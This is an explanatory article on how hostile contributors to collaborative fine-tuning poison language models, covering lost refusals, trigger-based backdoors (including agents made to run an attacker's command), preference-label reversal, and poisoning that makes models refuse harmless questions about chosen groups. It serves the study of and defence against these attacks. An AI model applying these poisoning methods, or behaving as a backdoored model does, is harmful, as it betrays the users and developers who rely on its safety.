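# How Many Poisoned Contributors Does It Take to Undo Collaborative Safety Training?

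## Joint training and what it means to lose safety

In collaborative fine-tuning, several parties train one language model together, each supplying data, computing power or finished changes to the model. These contributors might be hospitals, companies, university groups or a few thousand phone owners. The party that combines their work and releases the result is the coordinator (many papers say "client" and "server" for contributor and coordinator). Together, contributors can build a model that none of them could build alone. But the arrangement also lets strangers influence the training, and someone who wants the finished model to help with fraud or bomb-making can try to train it to do so. Whether this works depends largely on how much of the training such people control, which is hard to state precisely.

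### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each response more likely after its instruction.

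Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, sort these pairs by content. In a normal pair an ordinary instruction gets a helpful answer. In an aligned pair a harmful instruction gets a harmless answer, such as a refusal. In an unaligned pair a harmful instruction gets a harmful answer. A model that trains on enough normal and aligned pairs will explain how to make a sandwich and decline to explain how to make a bomb. Unaligned pairs teach the opposite habit, and they do it by exactly the same mechanism. (Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which ratings by people or by other models steer the training, but the pairs are enough to follow most of the experiments.)

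Good pairs take a lot of work to produce because people have to write or check them, and Ye and colleagues give this labour as the reason small parties need to collaborate. Privacy is the other reason. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe-FedLLM* that privacy and policy constraints often prevent anyone from gathering instruction and safety data in one place. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to share its patients' questions can still train on them using its own computers.

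### One round of federated fine-tuning

Federated fine-tuning leaves the data where it is and moves the model instead. The method goes back to a group at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who designed it for phones. One round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator picks a random sample of contributors and sends them the current model, θ(t).
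2. Each sampled contributor k trains the model on its own data for a short while and ends up with its own version, θ_k.
3. Each sends back θ_k, or just the difference between θ_k and θ(t). The examples stay at home.
4. The coordinator averages the versions into the next shared model: θ(t+1) = Σ p_k θ_k.

The weight p_k is the number of examples the contributor holds divided by the total held by everyone who took part in that round. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. The coordinator never sees the examples, so in plain FedAvg it has to trust the count each contributor reports.

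McMahan and colleagues tried averaging the weights of two small neural networks trained to read handwritten digits. The average was bad when the two had started from different random weights. But when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, it did better on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging gives everyone the same starting point in every round. As a side effect, whatever a hostile contributor adds in one round becomes part of everyone's starting point in the next.

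To limit network traffic, most of the safety experiments train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the rest of the model fixed. The formula's θ then stands for the adapter alone. For one chat model, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained 40 million weights out of 6.8 billion, or 0.59%.

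### Hostile and unwitting contributors

A hostile contributor trains on, or submits, material meant to make the shared model unsafe. Ye and colleagues assume this kind of contributor. Their attackers have only unaligned pairs and train on them deliberately. An unwitting contributor passes on poisoned examples without knowing it, perhaps because somebody tampered with its files or it downloaded a bad dataset. The scenario Li and colleagues describe is closer to this case, since outside adversaries may have manipulated some of the contributors.

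The average is the same either way if the examples and the local training are the same. But a hostile contributor can choose how concentrated its poison is. It can also skip honest training and directly alter the weights it sends back, which researchers call model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning. The attackers in both of these papers use only bad data and otherwise train normally, so the results describe a fairly limited adversary.

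An unwitting contributor will probably have a mixture of good and bad examples, and will presumably remove the bad ones once someone points them out. But a single bad public dataset can reach many honest contributors, and a project that checks only who its members are would miss this.

### Four measures of dose

The dose is the amount of poison in a training run. We can measure it as a share of contributors, a share of the data, a number of poisoned examples, or a share of the weight in the average. These measures are equivalent only in simple cases.

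A hypothetical federation has ten contributors and 9,000 examples. One contributor holds 4,500 examples, and the other nine hold 500 each. Exactly one of the ten is hostile, and all ten take part in every round.

| Hostile contributor | Share of contributors | Share of data poisoned | Poisoned examples | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, all its data poisoned | 10% | 50% | 4,500 | 50% |
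| Large, 90 of its examples poisoned | 10% | 1% | 90 | 50% |
| Small, all its data poisoned | 10% | 5.6% | 500 | 5.6% |

All three rows have one hostile contributor in ten, but they describe very different situations. The large contributor is a realistic case. McMahan and colleagues list unequal amounts of data per contributor among the defining properties of federated learning, since some people use a service much more than others.

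Sampling also changes how much weight a contributor has. If the coordinator draws only three of the ten contributors per round, the large one takes part in 30% of rounds. It has 4,500 of the 5,500 examples in those rounds, which gives it 82% of the weight, and it has no weight in the other rounds. Averaged over the run, its weight is about 25%, half its share of the data.

Most of the published experiments give contributors equal amounts of data. Ye and colleagues use ten contributors with 500 examples each, of whom three are hostile in the main experiments, and Tao and colleagues use the same sizes. The three hostile contributors hold 1,500 poisoned examples and make up 30% of the contributors, 30% of the data and, on average, 30% of the weight. But both groups sample three contributors per round over 100 rounds, so the hostile share of the weight in any one round is zero, a third, two thirds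 or all of it. By simple counting, about 29 of the 100 rounds should include no hostile contributor, and in about 18 the hostile contributors should outnumber the honest ones and so hold most of the weight. Li and colleagues have all 15 contributors take part in every round, which removes this source of variation.

The number of examples also doesn't measure how often the model trains on each one. In Ye and colleagues' setup, a contributor takes part in about 30 rounds, each with ten training steps of 16 examples, so the model trains on each of the contributor's 500 examples roughly ten times.

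### Three ways for safety to fail

Sometimes a model can already refuse harmful requests before joint training, and the training removes that ability. Li and colleagues study this case, starting with four chat models that their developers had trained for safety and that gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. The natural comparison is between each model before and after joint training.

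In other projects there is no safety to remove. Ye and colleagues start from a pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and the contributors are supposed to teach it to refuse in the course of the joint training. Hostile contributors prevent the habit from forming properly. The "loss" is then a difference between two runs, one with attackers and one without. Researchers can do both runs, but a real coordinator has only the one, and will see a model that is less safe than hoped without knowing whether to blame an attack or mediocre data. (Tao and colleagues name their models as Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without specifying pretrained or chat versions, so it is unclear which of these situations their figures describe.)

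Both are cases of open loss of safety: the finished model complies with harmful requests from anyone, and an ordinary test will show it.

This kind of test can miss a backdoor, because the model refuses harmful requests as it should unless the input contains a trigger, a particular feature that the attacker knows and the tester doesn't. Without the trigger, the model can score as well as a clean one. Ye and colleagues call their own attack "stealthy" because the hostile contributors' updates look much like the honest ones. Their attack is not a backdoor, so tests can reveal the unsafe behaviour without a trigger.

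### Safety rates and their judges

To measure open loss of safety, a tester sends the finished model a fixed list of harmful requests, often from the AdvBench collection, and a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the percentage of safe answers. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. For open loss of safety, the two rates add up to 100% if they are measured with the same requests and judge. They may not add up to 100% for a backdoor, because the tester measures the safety rate without the trigger and the attack success rate with it. A backdoored model could therefore score near 100% on both.

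A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate but be useless, so these papers also report some measure of usefulness.

The judge is usually a program. The crudest kind searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and labels it unsafe if it finds none, so it labels gibberish as unsafe and a harmful answer that opens with an apology as safe. Other judges are language models, such as MD-Judge, which classifies a request and its answer together. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues report results from both keyword matching, which they call "Rule", and MD-Judge. Li and colleagues use an OpenAI model and note that its verdicts are only approximate.

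The measured safety rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests, without any attack, to Vicuna, an open chat model. Keyword matching found 15 harmful answers, which gives a safety rate of 70%. A classifier trained on human preferences found 2 (96%), and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each non-refusal was found 12 (76%). Nguyen and colleagues caution that the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong.

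The gap between two judges' scores varies between models, so adding a constant doesn't convert one judge's scores into the other's. Ye and colleagues trained two models without attackers, on different sets of honest data. Keyword matching gave them safety rates of 83% and 79%, while MD-Judge gave 66% and 43%, a gap of 17 points for the first model and 36 for the second. The judges can also rank models in opposite orders. One model that was attacked and then repaired scored 77% by keyword matching, below the first model's 83%, but 84% by MD-Judge, above the first model's 66%.

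In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory to argue that comparing two success rates makes sense if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. Validity is a concern because a judge is only a proxy for the criterion people care about. They write about attacks through prompts and set fine-tuning aside, but the scoring step is the same. Federated experiments should therefore compare runs with and without hostile contributors using the same judge and the same list of requests, since comparing a 50% success rate from one paper with an 80% rate from another is mostly meaningless.

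In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which compares several judges, every pair agreed only moderately on individual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance on average. People graded answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and grades of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The sample contained only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy refusals were missing, and judges should do better on a typical batch of answers. The finding is more worrying for models in the middle of the range, where many answers are half-compliant, than for models that refuse or comply almost every time.

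The number of attempts also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 chat model, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful. The attack success rate rose to 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the judge that rated specificity and convincingness.

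## What happens as the share of hostile contributors grows

Tao and colleagues replaced honest contributors with hostile ones, a few at a time, and tested the finished model each time. They did this with no defence in place, before testing their own detector. Up to five of the ten equal-sized contributors were hostile, and the coordinator drew three of the ten in each round.

The honest contributors held conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two large collections of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The hostile ones held only harmful requests with harmful answers, either from BeaverTails, a public dataset that people labelled for safety research, or from MaliciousGen, which a language model wrote. Tao and colleagues ran all four combinations of honest and hostile data on both Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the safety rates on AdvBench, in percent, for two of the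 combinations.

| Model and data (honest + hostile) | Judge | 0% hostile | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | Keywords | 90.8 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 75.8 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama, WildChat + MaliciousGen | Keywords | 82.3 | 51.2 | 48.1 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama, WildChat + MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 52.7 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
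| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | Keywords | 97.7 | 77.7 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen, LMSYS-Chat + BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 96.2 | 66.9 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, WildChat + MaliciousGen | Keywords | 97.7 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, WildChat + MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 95.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 15.4 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, two hostile contributors out of ten lowered Llama's safety rate, as measured by MD-Judge, from 76% to 21%. Three more lowered it by only another 13 points. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, the first two brought the rate down to 7%, so the other three could lower it very little further. Across the four dataset combinations, two hostile contributors did between 81% and 96% of the damage that five did to Llama.

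Qwen was more resistant. With the combination of LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, its safety rate fell fairly evenly, and two hostile contributors did only 41% of the damage that five did. In the other three combinations, two did between 53% and 79% as much damage as five. So most of the damage comes before the hostile share reaches 20% for Llama, and usually for Qwen, but the two models' curves have different shapes.

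The damage looks smaller when measured by keyword matching. With half the contributors hostile, keyword matching still labels nearly half of Llama's answers safe, while MD-Judge labels fewer than 8% safe. Presumably many of the answers that only keyword matching labels safe contain a stock refusal phrase but still provide the requested help.

A coordinator who tested only for usefulness would probably miss all of this. Tao and colleagues scored the models for general helpfulness on MT-Bench. When Llama was trained on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, its score rose from 2.72 with no hostile contributors to 3.34 with five. With WildChat as the honest data, it fell slightly, from 4.17 to 3.88.

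The runs without attackers give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. With no hostile contributors, neither hostile dataset is used, so the runs listed under BeaverTails and MaliciousGen should be repeats of the same experiment. They differ by at most 2.5 points. Runs with attackers probably vary more, because the results also depend on which contributors the coordinator draws. With two hostile contributors in ten, about 47 of the 100 rounds should include neither of them, and chance could easily shift that by five rounds or so. The rise from 7.3% to 7.7% in the second row is only two more safe answers out of AdvBench's 520, so it isn't meaningful, but the fall from 76% to 21% is far too large to be chance.

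### Below 20%

Tao and colleagues have no measurement for hostile shares between zero and 20%. Coordinators would most want a number in that range, because a project that vets its members at all will hope to keep the hostile share well under 20%.

Ye and colleagues, whose design Tao's group copied, have one. They ran Llama 2 with one, two, three and four hostile contributors in ten, using WildChat as the honest data, BeaverTails as the hostile data and keyword matching as the judge. This happens to be a combination that the later experiments also used, so three models can go side by side (safety rates in percent, keyword matching throughout):

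| Hostile share | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.0 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
| 10% | 54.8 | not tested | not tested |
| 20% | 36.2 | 52.5 | 67.1 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 49.4 | 61.4 |
| 40% | 34.0 | 42.9 | 49.4 |
| 50% | not tested | 37.9 | 39.6 |

One hostile contributor in ten lowered Llama 2's score by about 24 points, and a second lowered it by another 19. The third and fourth made hardly any difference. These results show no sign of a safe zone in which the honest majority cancels out the effect of a single attacker. The score with one attacker was 55%, slightly below the 58% expected if it had fallen in a straight line between the results for 0% and 20% hostile contributors.

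Each round drew three of the ten contributors, so that single attacker should have taken part in about 30 of the 100 rounds, with a third of the weight each time. The other 70 or so rounds had only honest contributors but didn't repair the damage. The 55% probably overstates safety, because on the same data with 30% of contributors hostile, keyword matching gave 39% and MD-Judge gave 12%.

Li and colleagues tested a lower share, one hostile contributor in 15 (6.7%), as well as five in 15. Everyone took part in every round, so a lone attacker always had about 6.7% of the weight. The honest contributors trained on medical exam questions or maths problems, and the hostile ones trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Li's group tried three ways of training a small part of each chat model.

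The results for one and five attackers are reported together. With LoRA adapters, the attack success rate passed 70% by round 20 in most cases. With two lighter methods, which train less than a fiftieth as many weights, it typically ended between 40% and 60%. If "most cases" includes runs with one attacker, then a single hostile contributor in 15 was enough to remove most refusals from at least some of these models. That would be the most worrying result at any share of attackers, and it is worth replicating with separate figures for one and five attackers.

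Backdoors may behave differently. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence against them, includes undefended runs with one, two and three hostile contributors. In these runs, a standard backdoor attack called BadNets succeeded 13%, 15% and 73% of the time respectively when the trigger was present, and never without it. The defence's published false-alarm rates (one in nine, one in eight and three in seventy) fit a group of ten contributors, which would put the jump between 20% and 30% hostile. This looks much more like a threshold than anything in the tables above. However, it is one attack in one set-up, and tolerating two attackers in ten on this basis would ignore the results for open loss of safety.

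Two other papers from 2026 leave the gap below 10% open. *FedLNS* (2026) varies the hostile share from zero to 40%, with 10% as the smallest attack, and measures how well the model predicts text. Under plain federated averaging, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 28% over that range, but this is weak evidence about refusals. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) finds that a backdoor can begin to take hold at 2% and succeeds more than 85% of the time at 10%, but these percentages are shares of the data, spread among contributors who are all honest.

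Few of these experiments test hostile shares between zero and 10% because most use only ten contributors, so a single hostile one already makes up 10%. The groups are this small because training a language model many times over is expensive.

### Three in ten and thirty in a hundred

Ye and colleagues also tested groups of 50 and 100 contributors, keeping 30% of them hostile. The safety rate, as measured by MD-Judge, fell from 56% to 11% in the group of 50 and from 55% to 9% in the group of 100. In a group of ten, three attackers using MaliciousGen lowered the rate from 66% to 11% when the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat, and from 43% to 6% when it came from WildChat.

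Thirty attackers among 100 contributors did about as much harm as three among ten. This suggests that the proportion of attackers matters more than their number, at least at 30%. Ye's group didn't run the direct test, which would keep three attackers and add more and more honest contributors.

The damage when 30% of contributors are hostile doesn't depend much on the model or on the source of the harmful answers. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Llama 2's safety score, measured by keyword matching, fell from 83% without attackers to 50% with them, and Mistral-7B's fell from 90% to 46%. Safety also fell sharply when the hostile contributors switched to harmful answers written by two other language models.

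### Safety that never formed and safety that was lost

In Ye's experiments the attackers stop a habit of refusing from forming, while in Li's they remove one that already exists. The experiments by Tao and colleagues could be of either kind. In their runs without attackers, Llama's safety rate by MD-Judge depended heavily on the honest data, at 76% with LMSYS-Chat and about 53% with WildChat. Qwen's was about 96% with either. Since both models saw the same examples, Qwen probably had most of its tendency to refuse before this training. If so, the attacks mostly kept Llama from becoming safe and mostly reduced the safety Qwen already had.

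With three attackers among 15 contributors in Li's experiments, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini went from giving harmful answers on 1.3% of AdvBench requests to 83.5%. At the same 20% share, Qwen still gave safe answers to between a third and two thirds of requests. The chat models in Li's experiments don't support the idea, suggested by Qwen's gentler curve, that existing safety is harder to undo. But Li's contributors also trained much harder. They took 50 steps per round instead of ten, and their learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights, was 20 times higher.

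The honest contributors' data made a large difference there too. The 83.5% figure comes from a run where all 12 honest contributors trained on medical questions. The figure was 49.5% when they all trained on maths problems, and 77.5% when six trained on each. The attackers and their share of the weight were the same in all three runs. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it means that no single figure can represent the effect of a 20% hostile share.

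They also ran a shorter experiment in which the attackers left early. Nine honest contributors trained on medical questions, and three hostile ones joined them for the first five rounds only. By the end of those rounds, the attack success rate had reached as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. The honest contributors then carried on alone for several rounds, and the rates barely moved. A snapshot of the membership at the end of the run would have shown a hostile share of zero. (Later safety training did bring the rates back down.)

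### Attackers who teach the model to refuse

Hostile contributors can also make a model refuse too much, so that it acts as a censor. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) had them train a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject or from a chosen group of people. The targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Such a model passes the usual safety tests because it still refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

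The federated version used a pretrained Llama 2 and ten contributors with 500 examples each, all of whom took part in each of 30 rounds. With one hostile contributor, the model refused 59% of the targeted questions, averaged over the four targets. When that contributor also altered its own training objective, the model refused 66%. In both cases it refused fewer than 10% of harmless questions on other subjects. With two hostile contributors, the model refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party, or 98% with the altered objective, and the safety rate measured by MD-Judge was still at least 90%.

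Al Mamun and colleagues also plot results for hostile shares as low as 1%. The set-up they describe has ten contributors, so it is unclear what a 1% share would mean.

Do these numbers tell us anything about harmful answers? Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusing is the easier lesson. They measure how far an attacker has to move the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when the model's output probabilities stay as they were and grows as they shift. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p and the attacker wants to raise this to α. The smallest possible shift is

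α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

For example, raising refusals from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats, while raising a rare kind of answer from 0.01% to 90% requires about 8.0. The divergence is larger still if the attacker wants specific answers of that kind, whereas any apology will do as a refusal. The argument assumes the model already has some tendency to refuse, which is plausible for most models. So the 59% for one attacker in ten shows how much influence a single contributor can have, but it probably overstates how easily that contributor could teach the model to help with crimes.

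### How much damage needs no attacker

Honest contributors' data can also lower the safety rate. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced half of each honest contributor's LMSYS-Chat examples with programming exercises. Even with no hostile contributors, the safety rate measured by MD-Judge fell from 66% to 42%. Adding three hostile contributors lowered it to 7.5%. A coordinator who compared only 66% with 7.5% would attribute the whole 59-point drop to the attackers, although 24 of those points came from the coding data.

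*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports an even bigger contrast. When ten honest contributors trained only on ordinary instructions, the finished model had a safety rate of 38.5% by MD-Judge. When 3% of each contributor's examples (about 15) were safety examples, the rate was 95%. Leaving them out therefore lowered the rate by 56.5 points, slightly more than the 55 points Llama 3.1 lost on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails when two of ten contributors were hostile. The models and test requests differ, so the similarity is a coincidence, but a project that omits safety examples can end up roughly as unsafe as one under attack.

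Ordinary fine-tuning might unintentionally weaken the safety of a model that already refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this from their medical run with Phi-3.5-mini. When two robust aggregation rules kept the hostile updates out, the attack success rate stayed below 2%. Honest training on medical questions evidently did almost no harm to this model's safety, so the attackers caused nearly all of the 82-point rise in the undefended run.

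Ye's and Tao's groups can't answer the same question from their experiments, because neither tested its models before the joint training began. Their comparisons also have a small flaw, because each hostile contributor replaces an honest one. The number of honest examples therefore falls from 5,000 to 4,000 when two of the ten contributors are hostile, and to 2,500 when five are. In a real project, an attacker would more likely join without replacing anyone. Removing some of the honest data probably matters much less than adding the poison, since the remaining examples come from the same source, but no run separates the two effects.

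### Why the first attacker does so much

One hostile contributor in ten does half the damage that four in ten do, partly because a safety rate can't go below zero, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. As measured by MD-Judge, Llama 3.1's safety rate is already close to zero when 20% of contributors are hostile.

The makeup of the data probably matters more. Honest contributors' data is mostly ordinary conversations, with an occasional harmful request and refusal, while hostile contributors' data contains only harmful requests. Hostile contributors therefore supply a far larger share of the harmful-request examples, which determine the safety rate, than their share of the membership suggests.

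We can estimate the effect by assuming that 3% of each honest contributor's examples are safety examples, the share Al Mamun and colleagues use, since Ye's and Tao's groups don't report theirs. In a federation of ten with 500 examples each, an honest contributor would then hold 15 refusals. One hostile contributor would add 500 harmful answers to the other nine's 135 refusals, which is 79% of all the examples of how to answer harmful requests. Two would supply 89%, three 93% and five 97%. The share rises steeply and then flattens, much as the damage to both Llama models does.

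The same reasoning fits some of the other results. If Qwen already refused before the joint training, the honest examples weren't its only source of safety, and we would expect a gentler curve. In Li's experiments, the honest contributors brought medical and maths questions and no intentional refusals, so almost all the training examples about harmful requests came from the attackers, even when there were few of them. A smaller share of attackers would then slow the damage, but nothing would stop or undo it. This is consistent with both the reported effect of one attacker in 15 and the damage that remained after the attackers had left.

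The threshold in *FedGraph* is harder to explain this way. A backdoor's trigger presumably appears only in the attackers' data, so by this reasoning one attacker should have achieved more than 13%. Honest updates may dilute the attack before it takes hold, or the run may have been too short. Nobody has tested either idea at these doses.

If the estimate is roughly right, even a very small share of hostile contributors should do some harm. With one attacker among 100 contributors, the other 99 would supply 1,485 refusals, and the attacker would supply about a quarter of the training examples that involve harmful requests. A project could cut the attacker's portion to about 6% by raising the share of safety examples in each honest contributor's data from 3% to 15%. Ye's runs with 100 contributors don't test this, because every attacked run had 30 attackers.

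## How many poisoned examples are enough

Research on ordinary training, where one developer holds all the data, suggests that a collaborative project couldn't stop a single attacker from planting a backdoor just by recruiting more honest members. Recruiting shrinks the attacker's share of the data, from 1% among 100 equal contributors to 0.01% among 10,000, but a backdoor's success doesn't seem to depend only on that share.

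### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including some of every size, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random and written to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

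The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly garbled text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked about as well on both, although the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large for the largest model.

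Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were again similar. At a fixed model size, then, the clean text did little to dilute the poison. This counts against the explanation that results were similar across model sizes because larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text.

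The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned any refusals that a trigger could switch off. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The pretraining backdoors also didn't survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

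A cheaper set of experiments resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference either: four fully poisoned batches were enough whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. (A batch is the group of examples behind a single update of the weights.)

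The required number wasn't perfectly constant, though, and rose when poisoned examples filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, so packing many into one update would waste some of them.

### The same question in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a collaborative project does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion weights on a mix of three kinds of examples: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and a harmful answer. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

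The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service, whether to give harmful answers or to switch languages. Model size was fixed in each of these comparisons, so a larger model's faster learning can't explain the result. Safety classifiers, the separate models that some companies use to screen requests and answers, may have the same weakness. According to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic research shows how safety classifiers can be backdoored via data poisoning* (2026), a small and roughly constant number of poisoned examples could install a backdoor in them.

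Souly and colleagues also tried putting all the poison at the beginning or the end of fine-tuning, but they limit their conclusion about the number of poisoned examples to randomly shuffled data. Federated fine-tuning doesn't shuffle contributors' data together, so a hostile contributor's examples arrive in bursts, whenever the coordinator selects that contributor.

A second limit is that the number of refusals equalled the number of poisoned examples in every run, so only the ordinary instructions grew to 100,000. The experiment shows that adding ordinary instructions, such as requests for recipes or homework help, doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test whether adding more refusals would.

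In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were harmful requests with refusals. When they poisoned 2% of those 4,500, or 90 examples, the models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of harmful requests with the trigger, and to almost none without it. The backdoor formed even though there were 49 refusals for every poisoned example. This is a single ratio, but it makes it unlikely that the equal numbers in Souly's experiments explain their result.

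### Doses stated as a share

Other studies report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage and keep the dataset the same size, so they can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters. They do show how much the required amount depends on the behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a more dangerous behavior than gibberish. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker whenever a trigger was present. One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary feature of file names that could occur on the target's machines without the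 attacker's help.

The main result is a success rate of about 92% for the 4-billion-weight model. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if any run produced the command. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but this way of counting makes the figure hard to compare with success rates from single attempts.

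If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³². Setting this to 92.7% gives p ≈ 7.9%. The average rate per attempt can't be lower than that, but it could be much higher if the trigger nearly always works on some prompts and rarely on others. The table applies the same calculation to all three models.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger: success in any of 32 attempts | Lowest possible rate per attempt | Rare string: success in any of 32 attempts | Lowest possible rate per attempt |
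|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 0.13% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 0.35% |

All three models were trained on the same amount of text and the same poison, so the rise down each column comes from model size alone. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found the same trend when fine-tuning 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The larger models picked up harmful behaviour more readily. A project that moves to a larger base model shouldn't assume that a dose its old model tolerated is still safe.

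Hu and colleagues also lowered the dose for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string, using one run per dose. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the lowest dose is presumably due to chance. That dose amounted to 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that made Souly's models produce gibberish.

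Hu's 2,500 poisoned documents contain about 500,000 tokens, or 200 each, and Souly's 250 contain 420,000. Although the amounts of text are similar, Souly's documents reliably produced gibberish, while Hu's hardly ever produced a command. The command was harder to teach, and Hu's backdoor also had to survive several rounds of clean training. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate for behaviours other than gibberish.

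The wording of the poison mattered even more than its amount. At the same 0.1% dose, documents that stated the unwanted rule as fact led to 92.7% success with the ordinary trigger, while documents that showed example conversations led to 3.2%.

### Poisoned preferences, and attacks at two stages

After fine-tuning a language model on instructions and responses, developers often train it on preferences. People or models compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. One method trains a reward model on these labels to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the labels. An attacker can poison either method by reversing the labels on requests that contain a trigger.

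Early results suggested that an attacker must poison a fairly large share of the data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked through the reward model and needed to poison about 5% of the preference data to implant a general-purpose backdoor, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). PoisonBench, a later benchmark for preference poisoning, confirmed that such attacks are feasible, including against DPO. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's and PoisonBench, didn't examine what happens as the proportion of poisoned data changes. So the 5% threshold could apply to datasets of any size, or it could just reflect the number of poisoned labels that was enough in Rando and Tramèr's dataset.

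The training method also affects how many poisoned examples are enough. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the preference labels used to train a small Qwen model. With DPO, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time when 1.5% of the labels were reversed, and 100% of the time at 2%. With a reward model, it almost never succeeded, even at 5%. Perhaps the reward model had learned to favour harmful answers, but the language model never produced any for it to reward.

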